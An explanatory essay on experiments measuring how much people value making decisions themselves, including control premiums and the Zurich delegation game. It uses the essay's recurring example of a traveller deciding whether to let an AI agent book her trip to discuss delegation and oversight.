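# How much autonomy people will hand to AI agents when they value deciding for its own sake

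## Decision rights and the two kinds of value they have

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps, such as booking a trip, and takes actions on a user's behalf. Suppose a traveller wants four days in Lisbon in May. She can spend an evening comparing flights and hotels, or she can give an agent her dates and budget and let it search, choose and pay. Counting the price, the comfort of the hotel and the evening saved, suppose the agent's trip would be worth £12 more to her than her own. She may still want to book the trip herself. How common that wish is, and how much people will give up for it, will affect how quickly they hand work to AI agents and which controls they expect to keep.

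Economists describe her situation in terms of decision rights, where a decision right is the authority to make a binding choice. If the agent recommends a flight and she buys it, she has taken advice and kept the decision right. If the agent buys the ticket, she has delegated, which means handing a decision right to someone or something else. The person who hands it over is the principal, and the recipient is the delegate.

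The right to choose the flight has instrumental value for her to the extent that it gets her a better trip. Here that value is minus £12, because the agent chooses better. The right's intrinsic value is what she would pay to do the booking herself if the agent were certain to come back with an equally good trip. Intrinsic value can also be negative, since some people find choosing a nuisance or a worry. If she books the trip herself, the £12 she gives up is a control premium. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) defines the term as the monetary cost that people will bear to keep control over their own payoffs. Experiments find a positive intrinsic value on average, but inferring an intrinsic value from a control premium takes some care.

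### Separating the two values

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), split what a person gains by keeping a choice into two parts:

gain from keeping the choice = B + d

The instrumental benefit of keeping a decision, B, is the value of the option the person would pick herself minus the expected value, by her own estimate, of the delegate's pick. The intrinsic component, d, is the value she places on deciding for its own sake. If one Lisbon hotel is worth £100 to her and another £80, and she thinks the agent has a 75% chance of picking the better one, delegating is worth £95 on average and B is £5. With a d of £3, she will keep the choice as long as that costs her less than £8.

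In this model the person picks her favourite from a list in front of her, so B cannot fall below zero when keeping the choice is free. An agent that searches hundreds of fares does not fit this model, because it may find trips she would never have seen. B is then negative, as in the opening example, where she books the trip herself only if d is more than £12.

Freundt and colleagues treat d as a fixed sum because this simplification is easy to interpret. Their general model lets the extra value depend on the option, as when a mediocre hotel seems more pleasant because she found it herself. A fixed £3 might tip the choice of a hotel but would be too small to matter in the choice of a house, whereas a value that grows with the outcome would matter in both. The model also measures d only as a difference between two ways of deciding. A positive d may mean that she enjoys choosing or that she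 dislikes having someone else choose for her, and her willingness to pay would look the same either way.

### Why behaviour and surveys do not reveal d

When the traveller books her own trip even though the agent's was £12 better, an observer can infer that d exceeds £12 only if the traveller knew about the difference. If she believed that her own trip would be £8 better, she would have booked it herself even with a d of zero. She may also have tastes the observer does not know about, such as for an aisle seat or an early arrival, that make the agent's trip worse for her, whatever its price. Because these beliefs and tastes differ from person to person, an estimate of the average instrumental benefit does not help much, and the researcher has to know B for each individual.

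Economists have used intrinsic value to explain gaps in field data. Self-employed people, for example, often earn less than they could as employees, and an obvious explanation is that they value independence. Freundt and colleagues object that this attributes to a preference whatever the other variables fail to explain. The unexplained gap might equally come from errors in measuring income or from some advantage of self-employment that the data omit. They consider it infeasible to identify intrinsic value from observational data or surveys.

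Surveys have the same difficulty. Someone who answers that it is very important to make her own decisions may be thinking of the bad decisions others would make for her, which is an instrumental reason. Many standard psychological scales also measure how much control people believe they have over their lives. This does not show how much they value control, since a person can feel fully in control without being willing to pay anything for more.

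### Other motives that look like a taste for deciding

Even in an experiment where the outcomes are plainly visible, people may keep or give up a decision for reasons unrelated to d. Some of these are mistakes about B. The most familiar is overconfidence. A traveller who overrates her skill at finding fares keeps the booking because she expects a better trip. Illusion of control, a concept from the psychologist Ellen Langer, is the belief that one's own involvement improves the odds when it cannot, as when a gambler wants to throw the dice himself. Owens and colleagues insist on separating such beliefs from a preference for control, partly because the two have different implications for welfare. Money lost through a wrong belief is easy to count as a loss, but money spent on something a person really wants may not be one.

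Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. The traveller has a fair idea of how well she books trips but only a vague idea of how well the agent does, so she may prefer to book the trip herself. Owens and colleagues include this motive in the control premium. Freundt and colleagues would exclude it, arguing that a person who finds all the options equally good has no reason to mind not knowing which one the delegate will pick.

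Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can matter because the principal usually starts with the decision right and may experience delegation as a loss. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) point out that loss aversion could enlarge a control premium but could not create one by itself, since she would not feel the loss of a right she did not already value.

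A principal who cares about the other party's pay may delegate to benefit them, or keep the decision to spare them the work. An AI agent isn't paid, but the company behind it is. People may also delegate to avoid blame, as when someone who has to decide which of two colleagues will lose a bonus is glad to let another person do it. Blame avoidance can therefore hide a positive d or be mistaken for a negative one. A control premium equals the intrinsic value of a decision right only when the experimenter has ruled out all these motives, and experiments differ considerably in how many they exclude.

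### Certainty equivalents

Caution about risk can also be mistaken for valuing choice itself. The agent's trip might be better on average but carry a small chance of a missed connection and a night at the airport. A cautious traveller who turns it down to avoid that risk is looking after her own interests, but anyone comparing only average outcomes would wrongly conclude that she values choosing for its own sake.

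Economists handle this with certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure payment that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. An even chance of £100 or £20 pays £60 on average, but a cautious person might be just as content with a sure £52, which is then her certainty equivalent. For someone who enjoys a gamble, it might be £65. The certainty equivalent reflects the person's attitude to risk, which the average leaves out.

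People may bargain if simply asked for the number, so Bartling and colleagues use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The person names the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of the lottery, and a computer then draws an offer at random between the two possible prizes. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she receives the offer; if it is lower, she plays the lottery. Her figure affects whether she sells but not the price, so she does best to state it honestly. Suppose the lottery is worth £52 to her. If she says £60 and the offer is £55, she keeps the lottery when she could have had £55. If she says £45 and the offer is £48, she must sell for £4 less than the lottery is worth to her.

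Certainty equivalents make it possible to put a price on d. Suppose that keeping a decision leaves a person with one lottery and delegating it leaves her with another, and that she is exactly indifferent between keeping and delegating. Then, as Bartling and colleagues reason,

certainty equivalent if she keeps the decision + intrinsic value = certainty equivalent if she delegates

If she values the first lottery at £52 and the second at £58, the right to decide must be worth the other £6 to her. The method depends on her valuing both lotteries only as chances of money, with no mention of who decided what. Otherwise the £52 would already include her feelings about being in charge, and the subtraction would miss them.

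### Where the idea comes from

People believed that choosing has worth apart from its results long before anyone tried to measure that worth. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that for a person of tolerable common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his life is the best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. He also argued that people exercise judgement, perception and self-control only when they make choices, and that these faculties weaken without use. An economist could class this second argument as one about instrumental value, with a benefit that arrives slowly. Mill also imagined machines in human form that built houses, grew corn and tried court cases, and thought that replacing even the imperfect people of his day with them would be a considerable loss.

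Mill's argument is about what is good for people, however, and he did not assume that they wanted it. He saw most people's indifference to individuality as the greatest obstacle. His argument therefore gives no particular reason to expect a large control premium.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen brought the question into economic theory. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), he observes that if a consumer lost every option she could afford except the one she would have chosen, standard theory would consider her no worse off. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that books the flight she would have picked takes nothing from her. Sen asks whether economists are right to leave out the intrinsic value of freedom. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, quoted by Bartling and colleagues, writes that the central human capabilities on her list "have value in themselves".

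The self-determination theory of psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan treats autonomy, in the sense of not being controlled by others, as a basic human need alongside competence and relatedness. This gives a related reason to expect that people will pay to keep the right to decide. Bartling and colleagues also cite Adam Smith, who told his students in the 1760s that a democracy of slave holders would never abolish slavery, because people love domination for its own sake. Smith meant power over others, which differs from a say in one's own affairs, although a single decision right can confer both.

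### Authority, control features and oversight

The economics of organisations mostly developed without considering that people might value deciding for its own sake. In Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), a principal and a subordinate look for a project to carry out, and each may or may not learn enough to tell the good projects from the bad. Suppose the principal's favourite project would earn her 100, and she has a 30 per cent chance of finding out which one it is. If she does not find out, there is an 80 per cent chance that the subordinate knows his own favourite, which earns her 70 on average. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 70 = 69.2, less the cost of her own research. This calculation includes no value for being the one who decides. Control matters only as a means of getting better projects, so she should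 give it up whenever the subordinate's extra initiative is worth more to her than the power to veto his projects.

The same model contains a distinction, useful for thinking about AI agents, between what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. More than half of the 69.2 comes from projects that the principal approves while uninformed, when she has formal authority but the subordinate has real authority. She could overrule him at any time, but as long as she is uninformed and their interests are not too far apart, she does best to approve his proposal. Overload makes this more common, because a principal with too many matters under her authority has little time to study each one.

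Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms, but a user who supervises an AI agent can also have formal authority without much real control. A control feature is a product function that lets a user approve, adjust, override or stop what an agent does. Effective oversight is checking, by people or machines, that catches errors and harmful actions. A button the traveller must press to confirm each payment is a control feature, but it becomes part of effective oversight only if she reads what she is confirming and can recognise a wrong date or a fraudulent hotel. If she presses it out of habit, she has the formal authority to refuse a payment but little real control over what the agent buys.

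Intrinsic value attaches most directly to the control feature. A traveller who likes to have the last word gets it from the button whether or not she checks anything, so her willingness to pay for the button is weak evidence that anyone will catch the agent's mistakes. A program that silently blocks payments to fraudulent hotels may catch many of those mistakes, but it gives her no say. She might well pay for it because it makes her trip safer, but that payment would not reflect d.

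## Choosing between one's own answer and a better one

The traveller who books her own trip gives up £12 to do so. Economists and psychologists have studied similar choices in laboratory experiments, where participants can earn more by relying on someone or something else. The researchers also ask participants how good they think their own answers are, so they can estimate how much income people knowingly turn down.

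### Betting on a quiz answer

In the main part of their experiment, Owens and colleagues had 86 participants, largely students at the University of Delaware, take a quiz of ten logic puzzles. Beforehand, each participant looked at every question in her own quiz and an anonymous partner's quiz for 15 seconds each. She estimated her chance of answering each of her questions correctly and her partner's chance of answering each of his. She then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if she got a particular question right and a bet that paid $20 if her partner got a particular question right. The screen showed only the two probabilities she had stated. Because both bets had the same prize, she should have picked the one with the higher probability if she cared only about money, whatever her attitude to risk.

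To reward honest estimates, Owens and colleagues used a version of the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, with probabilities in place of prices. The computer drew a probability at random. If a participant's estimate for a question was higher than the drawn probability, she won $20 for answering that question correctly. If it was lower, she played a lottery that paid $20 with the drawn probability.

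With accurate beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves half the time, because each question was as likely to appear on one side as on the other. They did so in 59.9% of their choices, while their own estimates justified doing so in about 56%. Owens and colleagues therefore attribute about two thirds of the excess over 50% to overconfidence and the rest to a control premium. In most choices the two probabilities were far apart, and participants usually took the better bet. When the probabilities were within ten points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, although their estimates justified only 53.8%.

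The abstract of Owens and colleagues' 2014 version gives a wider gap, 64.9% against 56.4%, which other researchers have repeated. But the 64.9% comes from a separate group of 22 people, who chose while looking at the questions and never stated probabilities. Owens and colleagues suspect that people are embarrassed to pick the worse bet with their own estimates in front of them. That is plausible, but the wider gap compares one group's choices with another group's beliefs.

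Owens and colleagues estimated the premium from how far ahead the partner had to be before each participant would bet on him. Suppose a participant bets on herself when the two probabilities are equal and on her partner when he is 20 points ahead. Her switching point lies somewhere in between. If it is halfway, at ten points, she is willing to give up a tenth of $20, or $2. Under a stricter rule she gives up nothing, because she never turned down a better bet. Averaged over participants, the premium is $1.19 under the halfway rule and $0.62 under the stricter one, which are 15% and 8% of what a bet earned on average. Of the 69 participants whose choices fitted a single switching point, 45 paid nothing under the stricter rule, 18 paid to bet on themselves (about $3 on average) and six paid to avoid doing so.

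Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024), in *Preference for Control vs. Random Dictatorship*, repeated the experiment at Lancaster University with a different task, finding the cheapest of four baskets of fruit and vegetables. Participants chose their own answer 66.2% of the time, when their estimates justified doing so 53.9% of the time. For another group, the alternative was a coin toss between their own answer and their partner's. This group showed no such preference, choosing their own answer 52.3% of the time when their estimates justified 53.6%.

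A fixed value on control cannot explain this result. If the partner's answer is ten points better than the participant's own, the coin toss is five points better on average, so the participant gives up half the control for half the gain. Anyone willing to sacrifice ten points to keep full control should also be willing to sacrifice five to avoid losing half of it. Estache and colleagues connect the result to other evidence that people sometimes like to leave a choice to chance.

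### How much overconfidence explains

Dividing the excess between overconfidence and control works only if people report their beliefs honestly. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022) found that they do not, because the usual lottery method gives anyone who likes betting on herself a reason to exaggerate. The higher the probability of success she states, the more likely her pay is to depend on her own performance rather than a random draw.

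Benoît and colleagues asked 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich to estimate their chances of scoring in the top half on a logic quiz. Under the usual method, which bases pay on either the quiz result or a random draw, the average estimate was 64.2%. Some students instead had the random draw replaced with a bet on their own success at reproducing strings of numbers, so their pay depended on their performance either way. Their average estimate was 54.5%. Since the true average must be 50%, at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence under the usual method was deliberate exaggeration.

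This suggests that the quiz experiment understates the control premium. Suppose a participant privately gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%. If she inflates her own figure by 18%, the average that Benoît and colleagues measured, she reports 59%. When she then bets on herself, she seems to be choosing the higher expected payoff, although she is knowingly giving up an expected $1 (5% of $20). Owens and colleagues foresaw this bias and describe their estimate as a lower bound. This is correct unless people exaggerate their partners' chances even more.

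It is less clear whether participants were paying for control. In the quiz experiment, they always chose the bet themselves, and their partner never decided for them. They paid to have their income depend on their own answers. In another experiment, Benoît and colleagues found that people like betting that they have done well but dislike betting that they have done badly, even though both bets depend on their own performance. That looks more like pride in success than a desire for control.

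### Turning down a better adviser

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used a task in which skill could not help. In each of 120 practice rounds, 50 participants in London picked one of two coloured shapes. In half the rounds, the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one earned nothing. In the other half, the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one cost £10. The researchers told participants to look for any rules that made some shapes better, but there were none, and everyone was right half the time.

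In another 120 rounds, participants could leave the choice to an adviser, which they knew to be a computer algorithm. Each round brought a different adviser, with a stated success rate and a fee that the participant owed only if it picked the right shape. Take an adviser that is right 80% of the time and charges £2. In a round with gains, the two options are worth:

delegating: 0.8 × (£10 − £2) = £6.40

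choosing herself: 0.5 × £10 = £5.00

Participants who keep the choice give up £1.40 on average. Caution about risk doesn't explain this, since the adviser also offers a better chance of winning. Overconfidence explains part of it. Participants thought on average that they were right about 57% of the time, which would make their own choice worth £5.70, still 70p less than the adviser's.

Half the advisers were worth more than a participant's own choice, so anyone who cared only about earnings would have delegated half the time.

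| | Rounds with gains | Rounds with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds delegated | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Kept the choice when delegating was worth more | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Delegated when keeping the choice was worth more | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Control premium | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| Control premium, allowing for perceived ability | £2.50 | £3.53 |

The control premium in the table is the advantage an adviser needed before the average participant was as likely to delegate as not. In rounds with gains, an adviser had to be worth £8.15 when the participant's own choice was worth £5. Participants gave up much less than this premium, about 70p a round, because in many rounds they were right to keep the choice or the adviser was good enough that they delegated. They delegated about equally often in rounds with gains and rounds with losses, although one might expect people to hand over choices that can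 only hurt them, so as not to blame themselves for a loss.

The correction for perceived ability relies on each participant's single estimate, given at the end, of how often she was right. Someone who thought she had spotted a pattern may have felt much surer in some rounds than in others. But she should then have delegated too readily when she felt unsure, and participants seldom did.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants how often they had made the right decision about delegating. The average guess was close to the true rate, which works out at roughly three quarters. The researchers conclude that people knew they were losing money by keeping control, but this goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A participant can know that she got a quarter of these decisions wrong without realising that nearly all her mistakes were failures to delegate. Participants' guesses also correlated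 only weakly with their own performance, at 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains.

Some of the reluctance may have been algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the person or a human expert. The experiment had no human advisers for comparison, so it cannot show how much.

### Keeping authority at a loss

In the experiments so far, the delegate had no stake in the choice. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) gave the delegate a stake by turning Aghion and Tirole's model of a principal and a subordinate into a game for students in Zurich. The two players must settle on one of 36 cards. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Among the face-down cards, the principal's favourite pays her 40, the subordinate's favourite pays him 40, and the remaining 33 pay nothing. Each player can buy a chance of seeing all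 the cards, and the price rises steeply, from 6.25 points for a 50% chance to 25 for certainty. The principal starts with the right to pick the card. Before either player searches, she can hand that right to the subordinate for the rest of the round, and whoever lacks it can only recommend a card.

In two versions of the game, the other player's favourite card pays the principal 35 points, only 5 fewer than her own favourite. He also searches harder when he makes the decision, so a principal who wants to maximise her income, and expects him to maximise his, should always delegate. Principals delegated 35.5% of the time in the first version and 42.7% in the second. Those who delegated earned about 30% more than those who kept the decision in the first version, and about 45% more in the second.

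The principals who delegated may have differed from the rest in other ways, so their higher earnings do not prove that the others made a mistake. Fehr and colleagues therefore asked each principal how hard she expected the other player to search if he had the decision right and if he did not. By these expectations, 68% of the decisions to keep authority in the first version, and 92% in the second, lowered the principal's own expected income, assuming that she would have searched sensibly after delegating. In the second version the other player also earned more when he had the decision right, so generosity would have been a reason to delegate. Experience helped somewhat, but when Fehr and colleagues ran a 50-round game with a larger gain from delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

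### Ambiguity and regret

People may have kept these decisions because they disliked the vague odds of relying on someone else. Owens and colleagues tested this by varying what participants knew about their partners. One group saw only the partner's questions. A second also saw how confident the partner was of answering each one. A third saw all of this, plus the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had answered each question correctly. If vagueness explained the preference for one's own answer, that preference should have shrunk as the information improved.

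Across all choices, the excess of bets on oneself was 4.4 percentage points in the first group, 5.8 in the second and only 0.4 in the third. But the average individual premium, calculated by the halfway rule, rose from 4.1 points in the first group to 7.7 in the third. Owens and colleagues rely on the individual figures to conclude that the premium is distinct from ambiguity aversion. Those figures leave out anyone whose choices fitted no switching point, including a participant in the third group who bet on her partner six times against her own estimates. Each group also had only 26 to 33 people, so the test does not settle whether the premium is distinct from ambiguity aversion.

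A dislike of unclear odds is a less likely explanation for the choices between shapes. Participants knew each adviser's exact success rate but could only guess at their own, so this dislike should have pushed them towards the adviser, unless they distrusted the stated rate. It could still explain choices in the authority game, where a principal has to guess how hard the other player will search. She may prepare for the worst, and this would not show up in her best guess.

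Fehr and colleagues themselves favour regret as the explanation. A principal who has delegated may find her 40-point card and then see the other player choose the one that pays her 35. Principals generally searched harder when they held the decision right, so she can assume that she would also have found the card if she had kept that right, and could have picked it. After such a round, principals were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to delegate again than after a round in which the other player chose his card and they had not found their own. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time in a version where nobody could be overruled, because the player without the decision right could neither search nor recommend. In a comparable version with overruling, they delegated 41.3% of the time, even though delegating raised their income by more there.

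Principals who turned down more small gambles also delegated less. Fehr and colleagues take this as a sign of regret aversion, but refusing an even chance of winning 6 francs or losing 5 is also a standard sign of loss aversion.

In the model in their online appendix, Fehr and colleagues subtract a penalty from the value of delegating. The penalty grows with the income a principal misses when she is overruled, and if it is large enough, she keeps the decision even though delegating pays more. But she could also avoid this regret by delegating and not searching, since she would never find a better card. By the principals' own expectations, 75% of the decisions to keep authority in the second version would have earned less than delegating and not searching. Fear of being overruled therefore leaves much of the reluctance to delegate unexplained. The appendix also allows for regret at having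 delegated at all, which is much harder to tell apart from wanting to hold the right to decide.

The difference matters for predicting behaviour because regret depends on finding out what one has missed. A traveller who fears regret might let an AI agent book her flight if she never saw the flights it rejected, whereas one who values deciding for its own sake would be equally reluctant whether or not she saw them. Participants in the shape experiment kept too many choices for themselves even though they never learned how individual rounds turned out, so regret is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed a different delegation game in Zurich to measure how much people value deciding when such motives are excluded.

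## The Zurich delegation game

Principals in the authority game had to guess how hard the other player would search, and they could come to regret delegating. In 2014, Bartling and colleagues published a game in *Econometrica* that largely avoids both complications. In the first part, principals reveal the point at which they would be equally happy to keep a decision or delegate it. In the second part, they put a price on the gamble they would have faced under each choice. The difference between the two prices is an estimate of the intrinsic value of the decision right.

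### Two projects and a minimum requirement

A principal and an agent have a project that comes in two versions, one that pays the principal a little more and one that pays the agent a little more. Whoever has the decision right picks the version and also chooses a number up to 100, called effort, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs points, which participants later exchange for money, and only the person who chose it pays.

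In the first of ten games, success pays the principal 220 points under her own version and 190 under the agent's. For the agent it is the other way round. Failure pays each of them 100, and an effort of e costs e²/100. If the principal keeps the decision and picks her own version, she can expect

100 + 1.2e − e²/100

because each unit of effort adds 1% of the 120 points that separate success from failure. An effort of 60 adds 72 points and costs 36, which leaves her with 136, and no other effort does better.

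If the agent decides, she should expect him to pick his own version. Success then gives her only 90 points more than failure, but he pays for the effort, so she can expect

100 + 0.9e

where e is now the agent's effort. This comes to 136 when his effort is 40. A principal who cares only about her expected points should therefore delegate if his effort will be above 40 and keep the decision if it will be below.

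The principal does not know what effort the agent will choose, so a simple choice between delegating and not delegating would reflect her guess about it. Bartling and colleagues therefore ask her for a minimum requirement, the lowest effort at which she is willing to hand over the decision. The agent chooses his effort without seeing this requirement. If his effort meets it, he receives the right to decide, and otherwise she keeps it. Each player also enters the version and effort they would choose if they had that right, and whoever ends up with it must keep to their entries.

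The agent cannot see the principal's requirement, so raising it cannot make him try harder. A principal who cares only about her points does best to set it at 40. If she sets it at 55 and he chooses an effort of 45, she keeps the decision and expects 136 points, when delegating would have given her 140.5. If she sets it at 30 and he chooses 35, she delegates and expects 131.5 points, less than the 136 she would expect from keeping the decision. A requirement of 40 avoids both mistakes whatever she believes about his effort, and a dislike of unknown odds gives her no reason to change it.

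A principal who still asks for 55 is turning down delegation when it would earn her more points. At an effort of 55, delegating is worth 149.5 points to her, 13.5 more than she can expect by deciding herself. If she is indifferent between the two at that point, the right to decide must be worth 13.5 points to her. Her high requirement lowers her expected points only if the agent's effort falls between 40 and 55, so it makes no difference if he chooses 20 or 80.

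The players learn no results until the end of the session, and neither can find a better option that the other then ignores. They therefore have little reason to feel the regret that Fehr and colleagues suspected in the authority game.

### The same lotteries with nothing to decide

The figure of 13.5 points is right only for someone who is indifferent to risk and to the agent's pay. Most people are not, and the second part of the experiment allows for this. Each game leaves a principal with two lotteries. The control lottery is the gamble she would face if she kept the decision, given the version and effort she entered. The delegation lottery is the gamble she would face if the agent just met her requirement and picked his own version. For a principal who enters an effort of 60 and requires 55, they look like this:

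| | Chance | She receives | The other participant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control lottery: success | 60% | 184 | 190 |
| Control lottery: failure | 40% | 64 | 100 |
| Delegation lottery: success | 55% | 190 | 189.75 |
| Delegation lottery: failure | 45% | 100 | 69.75 |

After the ten games, each principal sees her twenty lotteries in random order and states the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The instructions do not mention that the lotteries come from her own earlier choices. She has no project to choose and nobody to delegate to, so her prices should reflect only the payments and their probabilities. The lotteries also pay another participant, because a principal who cares about the agent's pay will have considered it when setting her requirement, and her prices need to reflect the same concern.

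At her requirement, the principal was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, so

intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery

If she values the delegation lottery at 145 points and the control lottery at 128, the right to decide is worth 17 points to her. This is more than 13.5 because her own payoffs vary more in the control lottery, where she pays for effort even when the project fails, and a cautious person values that lottery less as a result. Caution alone does not create a gap between the two values, because a cautious principal with no taste for deciding would have allowed for the extra risk of keeping control. She would have set her requirement below 40, at the level where the two lotteries were equally good to her.

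The method depends on which version principals believe the agent will pick. Suppose a principal who puts no value on deciding for its own sake trusts the agent to pick her version. Delegating is then worth 100 + 1.2e to her, so she requires an effort of only 30. The researchers assume that he will pick his own version, so they construct a delegation lottery worth 127 points on average, 9 fewer than her control lottery. They would record a negative intrinsic value although she has none. Such trust makes the estimates too low, and it is not unreasonable. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran the same game in France and Japan. When the two versions paid differently, agents entered the principal's version 32% of the time in France and 9% of the time in Japan.

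### Size, stakes and conflict of interest

On average, the 69 principals in Zurich priced their delegation lotteries 16.7% higher than their control lotteries. For 83% of principals, the average gap over the ten games was positive. Principals with a large gap in one game also tended to have large gaps in the others, as one would expect of a fairly stable preference.

The delegation lotteries were only 7.1% better in expected value. This is the average income that principals were willing to give up, and in the first game it corresponds to a requirement of about 51 instead of 40. Much of the rest of the 16.7% reflects their aversion to the extra risk of keeping control. A forecast of how much money people will sacrifice to keep a decision should therefore start from the 7.1%. Herz, Freundt and Kopp later obtained a smaller estimate using a different method.

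All the Zurich principals were students who came to one laboratory, but the result does not depend on that laboratory. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in a paper also called *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the game with 60 individual principals in Cologne and found an average of 17.0%. In France and Japan, 89% of principals had a positive average value. But these participants were also mostly or entirely students, and the game is abstract and demanding, so the replications provide little evidence about how older or less educated people would behave.

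In games 6 to 10, which repeat games 1 to 5 with every payoff and effort cost doubled, the intrinsic value of deciding also roughly doubled. This suggests that the value grows with the stakes, although Freundt and colleagues treat it as a fixed sum for simplicity. A principal who always valued the right to decide at 13.5 points would require an effort of 55 in game 1 but only 47.5 in its doubled version. If that value doubled too, she would require 55 in both.

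Someone who had settled on a figure and ignored the stakes would also require 55 in both games. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found the same tendency in an experiment where this habit could not explain it. Participants in Hamburg stated directly how much they would pay to choose between two lotteries they had called equally good. They valued the choice more when the stakes were higher or the risk was greater.

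But even the high stakes were small. In the French sessions, 100 points were worth €2.50, so the largest prize in any game was €14. An experiment on this scale cannot show whether anyone would give up £21,000, or seven per cent of the price of a £300,000 house, to choose the house herself.

Bartling and colleagues also varied how far the two players' interests diverged. The principal's own version pays her 220 points in both game 1 and game 4, but the agent's version pays her 190 in game 1 and only 160 in game 4. She therefore has a stronger instrumental reason to keep the decision in game 4, and the requirement that maximises her expected points rises from 40 to 60. The intrinsic value of deciding, which excludes this instrumental difference, was lower when interests conflicted more.

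Part of this result may follow from the payoffs alone. Each unit of the agent's effort is worth 0.6 points to the principal in game 4, 0.9 in game 1 and 1.6 in game 5, where both versions pay her the same. A principal who always asks for 15 units more than her own interest justifies gives up 9 points in game 4, 13.5 in game 1 and 24 in game 5. She would seem to value the decision less when interests conflict, even though she followed the same rule in every game.

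Because the stakes also differ between games with more and less conflict, Ferreira and colleagues use a regression to separate the two effects. In France, the value of keeping a decision from a human agent fell by 0.34 points for each extra point by which the agent's version favoured the agent over the person delegating. In Japan it fell by 0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Nothing in these results suggests that the intrinsic value disappears when interests coincide. If the same is true of AI agents, an agent whose goals match the traveller's exactly would remove her instrumental reasons for keeping control, but she might still like to decide for herself.

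### Illusion of control and other explanations

Loss aversion or an illusion of control might have produced the same behaviour, so Bartling and colleagues measured both. For loss aversion, they offered participants a series of small gambles, as in the authority game. For illusion of control, they asked how much participants would pay to roll dice themselves. Neither measure was correlated with the intrinsic value of deciding.

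Ferreira and colleagues repeated both tests with similar results. Participants could pay up to 30 points to stop two electronic dice themselves, although the numbers changed too quickly for anyone to pick one. About 65% of the principals in France and 72% in Japan offered nothing, and the amount a principal offered was not significantly related to how much she valued decision rights.

The lack of correlation may only mean that the dice task measures the trait poorly. But the illusion would also have to be large. A requirement of 55 in the first game would make sense on expected points alone only if the principal believed that her 60% chance of success was really 71%, while taking the agent's chance at face value. She would have to believe this even though the instructions state that effort equals the chance of success for both players.

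Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, asked people about such beliefs directly. Their 138 participants in Amsterdam spent five minutes adding three-digit numbers and five minutes counting letters, earning 10 cents for each correct answer. Almost all preferred the adding. The researchers then hid the tasks behind the labels A and B, and participants had to repeat one of them. Participants could offer up to 50 cents to have their own pick count instead of another participant's. They also estimated their chance of getting the task they preferred if their own pick counted and if the other person's did. Both chances were 50%, because nobody knew which label stood for which task.

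Even so, 26% of participants thought they would do better by picking for themselves. They offered 26.4 cents on average, compared with 16.1 for everyone else. Sloof and von Siemens conclude that illusion of control can explain at least 44% of the willingness to pay. A simple comparison of averages suggests a smaller share, since the participants who correctly stated 50% in both cases still offered 15.1 cents, four fifths of the overall average of 18.8. Over half of them offered nothing, so this average comes from a minority who knew that choosing wouldn't improve their chances and were willing to pay for it anyway. The sums are small, but they show that illusion of control is not the only reason people pay to decide.

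### Risk, prices and misunderstanding

The two-part design assumes that people have the same attitude to risk in both parts. If principals ignored risk during the game but became cautious when they priced the lotteries, they would put a lower value on their control lotteries, and the researchers would record a positive intrinsic value even if there was none. Simulations by Ferreira and colleagues show a bias in this direction in almost all the games.

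The change in attitude would have to be extreme, however, to produce the whole effect. On a standard scale where zero means indifference to risk, participants would need to score at least 2 in the second part. Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which most people's choices fitted scores between −0.15 and 0.68. They also simulated people who misjudge probabilities in the usual way when they price lotteries. This produced a gap of 9.5 points in France and 6 in Japan, while the measured values ranged from 19 to 42. Some of the 16.7% in Zurich may therefore come from the pricing task, though probably not most of it. The pricing task doesn't affect the 7.1%, which comes entirely from choices in the first part.

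People also tend to overprice lotteries with large prizes, relative to how they rank them when choosing. This would inflate the estimates if the delegation lotteries had the larger prizes. In France and Japan, the delegation lottery had the larger prize in 56% of cases and the smaller one in nearly all the rest. The average chances of success were also close, at 64% for the control lotteries and 60% for the delegation lotteries. Because the two kinds of lottery differed so little, overpricing is unlikely to explain much.

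Principals may also have misunderstood the requirement. Someone used to thinking that employees slack off when nobody is watching might set a high requirement to demand more effort, forgetting that the agent never sees it. Participants had to answer questions about the rules before starting, but that does not rule out such a habit. If suspicion of lazy people were the cause, principals should have required more effort from a person than from a computer program. But the average requirement in France was 62 for a person and 65 for a program, a difference well within chance, and in Japan it was 54 and 64.

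### Replacing the agent with a program

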